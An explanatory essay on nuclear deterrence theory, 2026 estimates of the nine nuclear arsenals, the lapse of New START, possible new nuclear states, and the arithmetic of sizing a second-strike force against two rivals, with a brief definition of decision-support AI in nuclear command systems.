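# Nuclear deterrence among many states and the use of AI in nuclear crisis decisions

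## How nuclear deterrence works between two states

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A government that expects to lose its own cities if it attacks has little reason to start a war, however much damage its first strike could do. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, traces the field to Bernard Brodie, an American strategist who saw soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that preventing war would become the main goal of American security policy. Brodie and his successors were thinking about two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and militaries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the warning, analysis and planning that come before a leader's decision. Most of the terms used to discuss these changes still come from the two-state case.

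### The basic terms

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have 500 nuclear warheads. If A attacks B's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports to destroy B's nuclear forces before B can use them, A has carried out a first strike. Strategists use the term counterforce for targeting an opponent's weapons and command systems instead of its cities. If B can still inflict unacceptable damage on A after the attack, B has a second-strike capability. When both states have this capability, each can destroy the other no matter which strikes first, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

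Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It is lower when forces are easy to destroy on the ground, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early. A government can address that fear through launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but leaders must act on the warning alone.

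A may also promise to use its nuclear forces to defend an ally that has none. This is called extended deterrence. The promise is harder to believe than a threat to avenge an attack on A itself, because A would be risking its own cities to protect another country's.

These terms are inexact. In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, a strategist who claims to have invented the distinction between first and second strike warns that such concepts "bristle with ambiguities" even for professionals. "Unacceptable damage" is one example, as the arithmetic below shows.

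### How many warheads are enough

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that bombs deter an attacker only if they can survive its first strike and reach their targets. Many commentators in the 1950s believed that a few bombs on each side would make war unthinkable. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the bombs would arrive. Even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites and gave them extremely strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving the attack at about one in a million.

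A force that is to strike back, he argued, has to clear a series of obstacles. It must operate affordably and without accidents in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A short condition captures most of this:

N × s × p ≥ D

Here N is the number of warheads a state holds before the attack, s is the share that survives, p is the share of the survivors that arrives on target, and D is the number that must arrive to do unacceptable damage. With hypothetical values of D = 100, p = 0.8 and s = 0.25, A and B each need N = 100 / (0.8 × 0.25) = 500 warheads, and the example assumes each holds that many. On average, 125 of B's 500 warheads survive a first strike by A, and 100 of those arrive on target. A cautious planner would want a margin, because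 a force that delivers 100 warheads on average will often deliver fewer.

The number of warheads B needs depends heavily on the survival share, s. If B puts more of its warheads on submarines that A cannot find, and s rises to 0.5, 250 warheads are enough. If A's counterforce improves and s falls to 0.1, B needs 1,250. B can build more warheads, hide its existing ones more carefully, or plan to launch on warning so that fewer missiles are on the ground when the attack lands. B might do any of these only to keep the deterrent it already had, but A may well read a larger arsenal as preparation for a first strike.

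American planning in the 1960s shows how officials could set D. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that planning summarizes an account by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. Officials judged that the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry was sufficient. The office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. Two hundred warheads would raise these shares to 21 and 72 percent. A D of 100 would therefore have met the industrial threshold but not the population threshold. A D of 200, which doubles N to 1,000 in the example above, would have met both, though only narrowly for population.

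The threshold changed over time. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on arms control, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara started from 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. The blog also quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser of the period, as saying that Congress would find McNamara's choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles acceptably large, and that McNamara himself could not show that strategy required that number. Payne (2012) criticizes this method of sizing forces for its "apparent mathematical precision". The criticism is fair for D, which is a political judgment expressed as a number, but the condition is still useful for showing which changes make a deterrent harder to keep.

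Estimating s raises a different difficulty. Leitenberg (2026) notes of American and Soviet forces that cities and factories do not move, so the damage from retaliation depends mainly on the attacker's arsenal and is fairly easy to work out. Counterforce calculations are much harder because they depend on how the two sides' forces interact, so neither side can be sure of its own s, let alone the other's.

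That uncertainty feeds crisis instability. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) illustrates it with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks so. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes the same problem as a "multiplier" on small initial probabilities of attack. One could try to write the total probability as 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, where P₁ is the chance that the other side simply wants to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks its opponent does, and so on. Three such chances of 5 percent each would give a total of about 14 percent. Schelling found this formulation unsatisfactory because no rule generates the series and each term is a separate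 guess. Even without the formula, the burglar example shows how two sides that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war.

### Chicken and the credibility problem

Many deterrence theorists model a nuclear confrontation as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state can cooperate by leaving the existing order alone or defect by pressing for an advantage. In the version Zagare gives, the numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's rank first.

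| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| State A defects | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Conflict fails the test at once: if both are defecting, either one can move from its worst outcome to its next-worst by giving way. Mutual destruction is therefore never an equilibrium of this game, and on the classical view it can come about only through miscalculation or accident. (Players who randomize are an exception of a sort. If one treats the ranks as quantities, Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each side defects half the time, and then they collide by chance in one play out of four.)

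The status quo is not an equilibrium either. If B is cooperating, A does better by defecting, and the same holds for B. When neither state randomizes its choice, the game's only two equilibria are those in which one side wins and the other backs down. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain why the Cold War did not turn into open war between the superpowers.

Nuclear deterrence preserves the status quo by threatening to punish whoever upsets it, but that threat may not be credible. Suppose A has already struck B. Retaliation would kill millions of people in A without bringing back anyone in B, and it might provoke A to fire any weapons it had kept in reserve. B's leaders would therefore have little reason to retaliate, and if A expects this, the threat is unlikely to deter it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observes that a threat is inherently implausible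 if carrying it out would harm the threatener. He suggests that the threatener can address this by making an irrevocable commitment, staking something they would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or seeming (or being) irrational.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling proposed threatening a risk of destruction instead of certain destruction. A person in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over unless his companion rows is easier to believe if he starts rocking it, because the boat may then capsize whether he wants it to or not. Similarly, a state that sends troops into a disputed area or raises the alert level of its forces need not claim that it would ever choose all-out war. It only has to create a situation that neither side fully controls. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper toward a chasm, where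 a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him.

Schelling used a simple model to work out how large the risk of war must be to deter an opponent. In the model, the opponent gets 0 by complying with the threat, gains 1 by defying it without punishment, and loses X if there is war. If defiance leads to war with probability π, its expected value is (1 − π) − πX, which falls below zero once π exceeds 1/(1 + X). If war would be 99 times as bad for the opponent as the prize is good, a risk slightly above 1 percent is enough to deter. The threatening side should also keep π as close to that minimum as it can, because a threat of any size may fail if the message doesn't get through or the opponent values things differently than everyone assumed.

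The approach also offers an explanation of extended deterrence. American troops in Western Europe could serve as trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war, even if no president would deliberately sacrifice New York to save a European city. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* has since formally modeled a related idea. In the model, conventional arms shift the balance of power and also affect how long a war lasts, which in turn affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

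But the danger has to be real, or the opponent will not respond to it, and it accumulates over time. A 1 percent risk of war each week comes to about 41 percent over a year. Schelling attributed this risk to false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misread intentions, and the ordinary disorder of government, in which a hurried decision may depend on who is present and which studies are finished. Changes in how governments receive warning and make decisions therefore change the threat, even if no one intends them to.

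### Zagare's objection

Zagare thinks classical deterrence theory contradicts itself because it assumes that players are rational when a threat deters them but irrational when they promise to carry one out. He argues that the theory's founders state this contradiction openly. In *Tri-polar Deterrence*, for example, he cites Brodie's remark that the enemy must expect its victim to be "vindictive and irrational" once attacked. Inconsistent premises can support almost any conclusion, and Zagare points out that classical theorists have argued both for and against letting Iran acquire nuclear weapons.

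Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour built an alternative, perfect deterrence theory, in which players choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. A threat is capable if the other side would prefer the status quo to having the threat carried out, and credible if the side making it would prefer carrying it out to giving in. In the simplest version, a challenger may make a demand, the defender may concede or resist, and the challenger may then back down or fight. Suppose both regard war as the worst outcome. The defender would resist a demand because it expects the challenger to back down, and the challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence holds even though neither side has a credible threat. Now suppose the challenger would rather fight than back down, while the defender still regards war as the worst outcome. The defender would concede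 to avoid war, so the challenger makes its demand and deterrence fails.

Schelling's use of chance partly answers the objection, since a rational leader can run a small risk of a disaster that he would never choose outright. It helps less with retaliation after a full first strike, when there is nothing left for the risk to prevent. But the attacker still has to consider that a shattered government may hit back out of anger, confusion or standing orders, and by Schelling's reasoning a small chance of that could be enough to deter an attack.

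Classical theorists regard deterrence between two nuclear states as very robust, and more so as the cost of war rises. Zagare's models with incomplete information always have an equilibrium in which nobody contests the status quo, but they usually also have others in which deterrence can break down. He also argues that beyond a certain point extra destructive power adds nothing to deterrence and can make promises to allies less believable. He cites a good deal of supporting evidence, but he is judging his own theory, and much of the evidence is not about nuclear weapons. One of the larger studies, by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush, covers 2,536 settlements of conflicts between 1816 and 1992. Most of that period came before nuclear weapons, so the study is better evidence for his account of deterrence in general than for how nuclear-armed states behave.

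### What the two-state model takes for granted

Both schools, as Zagare acknowledges, have concentrated on pairs of states. Applying their conclusions to a real crisis means relying on several conditions:

- The victim knows who attacked. An attacker that expects to remain unidentified, or expects the blame to fall on someone else, has less to fear from retaliation.
- Each state has one opponent to satisfy. The condition N × s × p ≥ D covers a single rival, and a second one raises the question of whether the same warheads can deter both.
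- Leaders have time to decide. Wohlstetter counted making and communicating the decision among the obstacles to retaliation, and launch on warning leaves them only the interval before the warheads land.
- Each side can read the other's signals. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a war on any given day. It works as a threat only if the opponent knows the odds and knows how to make it stop.
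- Leaders fear destruction. The arithmetic of small risks needs a large X. Schelling himself allowed for burglars who steal for fun, whom no available threat would stop.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, rules and systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders, including the order to retaliate, to forces. Decision-support AI is software that uses machine learning, which finds patterns in data, to detect, assess, predict or recommend while a person decides. One common form is the machine-learning classifier, which learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into categories. For instance, it could separate satellite images of mobile missile launchers from images of ordinary trucks. A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. It answers questions in ordinary language, so an officer could ask it to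 assess an opponent's intentions or recommend a response.

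## Who has nuclear weapons, who is building more, and who may join them

Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. People who say that these weapons are spreading may mean a build-up, in which a state that already has them makes more or readies more for use, or proliferation, in which a state that had none acquires them.

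Several nuclear arsenals are growing, and analysts can estimate how many warheads are being added. No state has joined the group since North Korea, which carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. Forecasts about which states may join next are based on uranium stocks, speeches and opinion polls.

### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate the size of each arsenal for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They put the world total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads and sort these by how soon a government could use them. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading them onto a launcher. Together, these two groups make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads have left the stockpile and are waiting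 to be dismantled.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | +91 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 0 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | +20 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 0 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | – | 225 |
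| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | +10 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | 0 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | 0 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | +10 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | +131 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

(A dash means none, a negligible number or no estimate.)

Russia and the United States still hold about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads. The other seven nuclear-armed states have 1,645 among them. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, and nearly all of those are Russian or American.

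### Why the total falls while usable stockpiles rise

The world's total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 between January 2025 and January 2026. Over the same year, military stockpiles grew by 131 warheads and the number of retired warheads fell by 185. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons, which does not reduce the number they could fire.

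That decline will not last. The American and Russian stocks of retired warheads shrank by 265 in 2025. (The net figure is smaller because SIPRI counted 80 retired French warheads for the first time.) At that pace, the two countries would run out of retired warheads in about nine years. Kristensen and Korda expect the total to start rising sooner, because dismantlement is slowing while new warheads enter service. The United States reported dismantling only 184 warheads in 2020, far fewer than analysts had assumed.

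The estimated rise of 131 warheads is probably much larger than the number the world actually added that year. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, and most of that came from SIPRI revising its estimate of Russia's tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield. The other 40 are Chinese, Indian and North Korean.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Kristensen and Korda base their estimates mainly on reports and observations of each state's forces and on the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. This leaves much uncertainty about North Korea, which may have made enough material for at least 90 warheads, though SIPRI thinks it has assembled about 60. There is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which it would need to threaten most American cities.

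Estimates of Russia's arsenal differ mainly over tactical weapons. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for strategic (long-range) forces. That leaves about 2,000 tactical warheads, whereas SIPRI estimates 1,794. The two strategic estimates are almost identical, so the gap of about 200 between the totals comes from tactical weapons, which Russia keeps in storage and no treaty has ever required it to declare. American officials predicted in 2020 that the tactical arsenal would grow significantly, but it has not yet done so, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook.

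Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so its figure of 90 warheads is especially uncertain. Official statements can also be misleading. The British government said in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but SIPRI thinks the number stayed at about 225.

### What the smaller nuclear powers are building

China's stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025. SIPRI calls this the fastest expansion of any country, which is true of the number of warheads added, excluding the revised Russian estimate. North Korea's stockpile grew faster in percentage terms, by 20 percent compared with China's 3 percent.

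China's build-up is easier to see in its missiles. Kristensen and Korda list about 475 Chinese ICBM launchers, compared with 400 American and 324 Russian ones. But they assign only about 410 warheads to the Chinese missiles, compared with 800 to the American and nearly 1,100 to the Russian. China has also loaded missiles into three new silo fields. The US Defense Department counted more than 100 of these missiles in 2025, while SIPRI reported hundreds in its press release. No public evidence shows that any of the missiles in these silos carry nuclear warheads.

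China might have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To grow from 620 to 1,000 by the start of that year, it would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times the estimated increase in 2025. It would then have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has today. Коммерсантъ's *Трамп*, an article in a Russian business daily, reports President Donald Trump as saying that China could match the American arsenal in five years, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

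China and India may also have stopped storing all their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, as both are thought to have done for decades. SIPRI now estimates that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads, some of them on submarines, and that India may occasionally send about 12 to sea on one submarine. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the estimate for China relies partly on what American officials have said in private.

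Even so, the change would matter for crisis stability. A crew must fetch a warhead from its depot and fit it before it can be fired, and other governments may notice. Keeping warheads on submarines at sea makes them much harder to destroy in a first strike but removes that delay. China is also building an early-warning system that could let it launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, although it still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

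India's planners increasingly focus on missiles that can reach all of China, though Pakistan remains a concern. India has begun to field the Agni-V, a missile that can carry several warheads aimed at different targets. It commissioned its third nuclear-armed submarine in April 2026, according to press reports, and expects a fourth in 2027. Pakistan's stockpile did not grow in 2025, but the country is accumulating material for more warheads and developing its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, which has worked in only a few tests. India's conventional strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions, so neither government can treat its nuclear weapons as separate from a conventional war.

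North Korea has promised to expand its arsenal "exponentially". The arsenal grew from 50 to 60 warheads in a year, and the country seems to be speeding up its production of nuclear material. It has also displayed a new ICBM, the Hwasong-20, which could eventually carry more than one warhead. It had not tested this missile by January 2026.

France and the United Kingdom had been reducing their arsenals or holding them steady. Both have now changed direction, though neither stockpile has measurably grown yet. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered more warheads and that France would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. France also plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft at Luxeuil, in the east of the country, by 2035, which would probably double the number it has.

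In 2021, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and stopped publishing figures for its arsenal. It may not need to build many new warheads to reach the ceiling. The 105 warheads that SIPRI lists as stored include retired ones that Britain has not dismantled, and Kristensen and Korda think it will probably return these to service.

### The end of New START

The largest increase in deployed weapons could come from the two countries that already deploy the most. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, and it expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives its terms. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The COVID-19 pandemic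 halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. (The deployed totals in the table are higher than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out tactical weapons.)

Both countries kept within the limits by putting fewer warheads on their missiles than the missiles can carry, and they kept the rest. SIPRI's tables imply that the United States has about 1,325 warheads in storage that belong to missiles already in service, and Russia about 420. Loading them would take time, and some submarines are always under repair, but neither country would have to build new warheads. American advocates of loading the stored warheads present it as a response to China's build-up, since the United States must now plan for two large nuclear rivals.

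No binding agreement has replaced the treaty. Russia offered to keep to its warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. But Moscow says Washington never replied, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

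The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China. China has refused, pointing to its much smaller arsenal. This difference in size makes a three-way deal difficult. An equal limit at the old New START level would not constrain China, because it deploys so few warheads. An equal limit on stockpiles at China's present level would require the United States to give up about five-sixths of its warheads, and Russia slightly more. Russia also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, so the talks could easily expand to five parties.

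Trump said in October 2026 that he was negotiating with Russia and China on nuclear reductions. On November 19 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association wrote in December that no negotiations were taking place in any format, and that a formal nuclear dialogue among the three countries, Britain and France had produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010. The group campaigns for disarmament, but the summit declaration supports its account.

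### Nuclear sharing

Some states without nuclear weapons of their own host another state's weapons or would help deliver them. Under the sharing arrangements of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 bombs at bases in Europe, and allied pilots would deliver some of them in a war. American forces keep custody of the bombs, and this kind of arrangement does not create a new nuclear state.

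Interest in nuclear sharing has grown since 2022, which Kristensen and Korda attribute to fear of Russia and doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons on submarines, plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Polish officials have said they would like to host such bombs, and Finland and Sweden have signaled that they might accept them in wartime.

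In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and Britain agreed that their nuclear forces, while independent, "can be coordinated". This was France's first public commitment of this kind to any partner. Macron has since said that France is discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany and Britain. Under his new policy, France could station nuclear weapons in other European countries.

Russia may have made a similar arrangement with Belarus, whose president claims to have dozens of Russian warheads on his territory. A depot near Asipovichy now has the fences, rail link and air-defense positions expected at a nuclear storage site, and Russia has shown its new Oreshnik missile operating in the country. As of January 2026, however, no public image proved that the warheads were there.

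### The treaty against new nuclear states

The main legal barrier to a tenth nuclear state is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the five nuclear states it recognizes (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to work toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

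The treaty's members hold a review conference every few years. The 2026 conference, which ended on May 22, was the third in a row to end without a final document. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, calls this another blow to the bargain between the two groups and argues that the current build-ups will undermine it further. He may be right that the treaty is losing legitimacy, but its members are still bound by their obligations under it.

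### Which states might be next

A country that is able to make a nuclear weapon may not decide to make one, and public debate about it can continue for decades without a decision. Iran is the most urgent case because it has most of the technical means and inspectors cannot see what it is doing with them.

Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, last estimated that Iran held more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to over 90 percent for weapons. Reaching 60 percent is by far the longest part of the process. Ignoring losses, 1 kilogram of uranium-235 comes mixed into about 143 kilograms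 of natural uranium. The mixture weighs 1.7 kilograms at 60 percent and 1.1 kilograms at 90 percent. For each kilogram of uranium-235, Iran has removed about 141 kilograms of unwanted material and has little more than half a kilogram left to remove to reach 90 percent.

The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its rough planning figure for one weapon. Iran's stock contained about 264 kilograms, enough for around ten weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. To make a weapon, Iran would have to recover the material, probably enrich it further, turn it into metal and build a working warhead.

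Another enrichment plant may have survived the bombing. Iran told the IAEA about it the day before the bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it. They believe it is at Isfahan but do not know exactly where. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "increasingly concerned" about the site.

Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities ever since. A memorandum signed in June 2026 to end a further war raised hopes that they would return, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but the inspectors had not returned by the autumn. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses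 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). This doesn't show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, but if it had, other governments might not find out in time. A rival that fears being too late has a reason to attack early.

Japan is probably the most capable of the other candidates. It can enrich uranium, and it owns many tonnes of plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. South Korea has advanced missiles and a large nuclear power industry, but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Public debate about building nuclear weapons goes much further there than in Japan, and polls have repeatedly found majorities in favor of a national arsenal. SIPRI observes that debates in East Asia during 2025 "hinted at a growing role for nuclear weapons" in the strategies of states without them. That could as easily mean relying more on American weapons as building their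 own. Japan and South Korea both remain in the NPT.

Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, so building a bomb would take years, but it may hope for protection from Pakistan.

Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact in September 2025. Pakistan's defense minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia, but he reportedly also said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". A Saudi official said the pact covered "all military means". The vagueness may be deliberate, since an attacker would have to allow for a response that Pakistan has never clearly promised.

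Germany has the industrial base for a weapons program, including a commercial enrichment plant. But German, Polish and Swedish leaders have instead discussed protection by American, French or British weapons, in some cases based on their own soil. If those arrangements satisfy them, Europe could have more nuclear bases without another nuclear state. A national arsenal will be easier to argue for if they come to doubt that any ally would risk its own cities for theirs.

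## Sizing a nuclear force against two rivals at once

After the Cold War, American planners sized their nuclear forces against Russia and assumed that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China. China's build-up has made that assumption harder to defend. Specialists call the argument over what should replace it the "two-peer" debate, where a peer is a rival with a comparable arsenal. Much of the debate depends on arithmetic, which readers can follow by extending the second-strike condition for two states, N × s × p ≥ D.

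### What a second rival does to the arithmetic

In the earlier example, State B needs 500 warheads to land 100 on A (D = 100), because a quarter survive A's first strike (s = 0.25) and 80 percent of those arrive (p = 0.8). Suppose there is also a third state, C, that is as well armed as A and equally hostile to B.

The worst case for B is that A and C strike together. Suppose they aim at the same targets, and each attack leaves a quarter of the force intact, independently of the other. The share that survives both is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. B must also be able to devastate two countries instead of one, so D rises to 200:

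N = 200 / (0.0625 × 0.8) = 4,000

B needs eight times as many warheads as before. Lower survival accounts for a factor of four, and the second country for a factor of two.

If half of B's warheads are instead on submarines at sea that neither rival can find, s is 0.5 whether one rival attacks or both do. B then needs 250 warheads against A alone and 500 against A and C together.

There are also two cases in between. In one, A attacks while C stands aside, and B wants to retaliate against A and still have enough weapons left to deter C. Andrew Krepinevich, a defense analyst, analyzes this case in *The New Nuclear Age*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He assumes that the United States needs 400 surviving weapons to deter one rival and that a force of 1,550 would provide them. On those assumptions, it needs 800 surviving weapons for two rivals, and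 therefore a force of about 3,100.

In the other case, C attacks after B has retaliated. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, call this the "third man in" problem. With the example's numbers, B would need 2,500 warheads. A's strike leaves 625. B fires 125 at A, and 100 arrive. C then attacks the remaining 500 and leaves 125. B fires these at C, and 100 arrive.

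| What B prepares for | Warheads needed if each attack leaves a quarter | Warheads needed if half are always safe at sea |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 500 | 250 |
| One rival attacks, and B must still deter the other | 1,000 | 500 |
| One rival attacks, B retaliates, then the other attacks | 2,500 | 500 |
| Both rivals attack together | 4,000 | 500 |

Lieber and Press think a joint attack is extremely unlikely, because the two governments would have to share very sensitive information and run an extraordinary risk. They worry more about a third country outside the conflict, which can affect it even without acting. If country A expects country B to hold back its retaliation for fear of country C, A may feel freer to threaten B.

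The figures for the exposed force hold only if the two attacks are independent. If B's survivors are mobile missiles that A could not find, C may not find them either, and the second attack would destroy little more. But if A and C share information, C can concentrate on what A missed. The share that survives also depends on the size of the force. Krepinevich reports a general view that an attacker must use two to four warheads on each silo, so destroying 400 American silos would take 800 to 1,600 warheads, more than China's whole stockpile today. A larger force gives B this protection only if the new warheads go on new launchers, because adding warheads to existing missiles gives the attacker no more targets to hit.

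### Why three states cannot all match the other two

Some planners want parity, meaning a force as large as the opposing one. With two states, both can have it. With three states that each want to match the other two combined, it is impossible. Call the arsenals a, b and c, all greater than zero. The three demands are:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Suppose three states have arsenals of size a, b and c, and each wants to match the other two combined. This requires a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b. Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is impossible for any positive total. Even two of these demands conflict, since adding the first two gives 0 ≥ 2c, which is false if the third state has any weapons. At most one state can match the other two combined, and only if they accept this.

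If three rival states each try to match the other two combined, their arsenals grow quickly. Suppose each starts with 1,550 warheads and they take turns building up to the sum of the other two. The first goes to 3,100, the second to 4,650 and the third to 7,750, which leaves the first far behind again. Krepinevich expects something like this and calls it a "Red Queen's arms race".

Krepinevich thinks mutual assured destruction breaks down among three states for the same reason. But a state doesn't have to match its rivals to deter them. In the right-hand column of the table, 500 warheads deter both rivals, and all three states can have 500 at once. Krepinevich's conclusion holds for exposed forces, where each state's additions can make the others less safe. He accepts that submarines are an exception for now, but points out that they must return to port, where they are easy to hit. This limits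 how much of a force can be safe at any moment, but a navy can rotate its submarines to keep some at sea. The United States typically has eight to ten there.

### What this means for treaties

American treaties with Moscow set equal or nearly equal limits. Among three states, an equal limit leaves each with half of what its rivals hold together. A government that compares itself with one rival at a time can accept this, but according to Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, Washington cannot as long as American plans call for threatening Russian and Chinese nuclear forces simultaneously. Neither Moscow nor Beijing would sign a treaty that allowed the United States more. China went without a large arsenal for decades, but it would not agree in writing to be inferior.

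An equal limit might still work if it applied to something the three countries already have in similar numbers. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that each state pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the limit in New START. The United States had 659 when it last exchanged figures with Russia, in 2022, and Russia had 540. Lewis estimates China's total at about 492, or 642 if it loads every launcher. No state would have to dismantle anything, and the states could check each other's numbers by satellite, so China would not have to admit inspectors.

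As Lewis acknowledges, the pledge would not limit warheads, and all three countries could load more onto their existing launchers. The counting rules also fit China badly, because many of its silos may be empty. Lewis proposes the pledge mainly to gain time before new launchers enter long-term budgets and become hard to cancel. A rough limit could be enough for that purpose.

### Whether three rivals are less stable than two

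Beyond the numbers, Krepinevich worries that a third nuclear power gives each state more reason to strike early, because a state that waits and is hit first must then face two armed rivals with a damaged force. He thinks gunfighters are a better comparison than the scorpions in a bottle to which Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, compared the two superpowers. Each scorpion could kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Adding a third power might seem to make everyone more careful, since an attacker would use up weapons and become more vulnerable to the state that stayed out.

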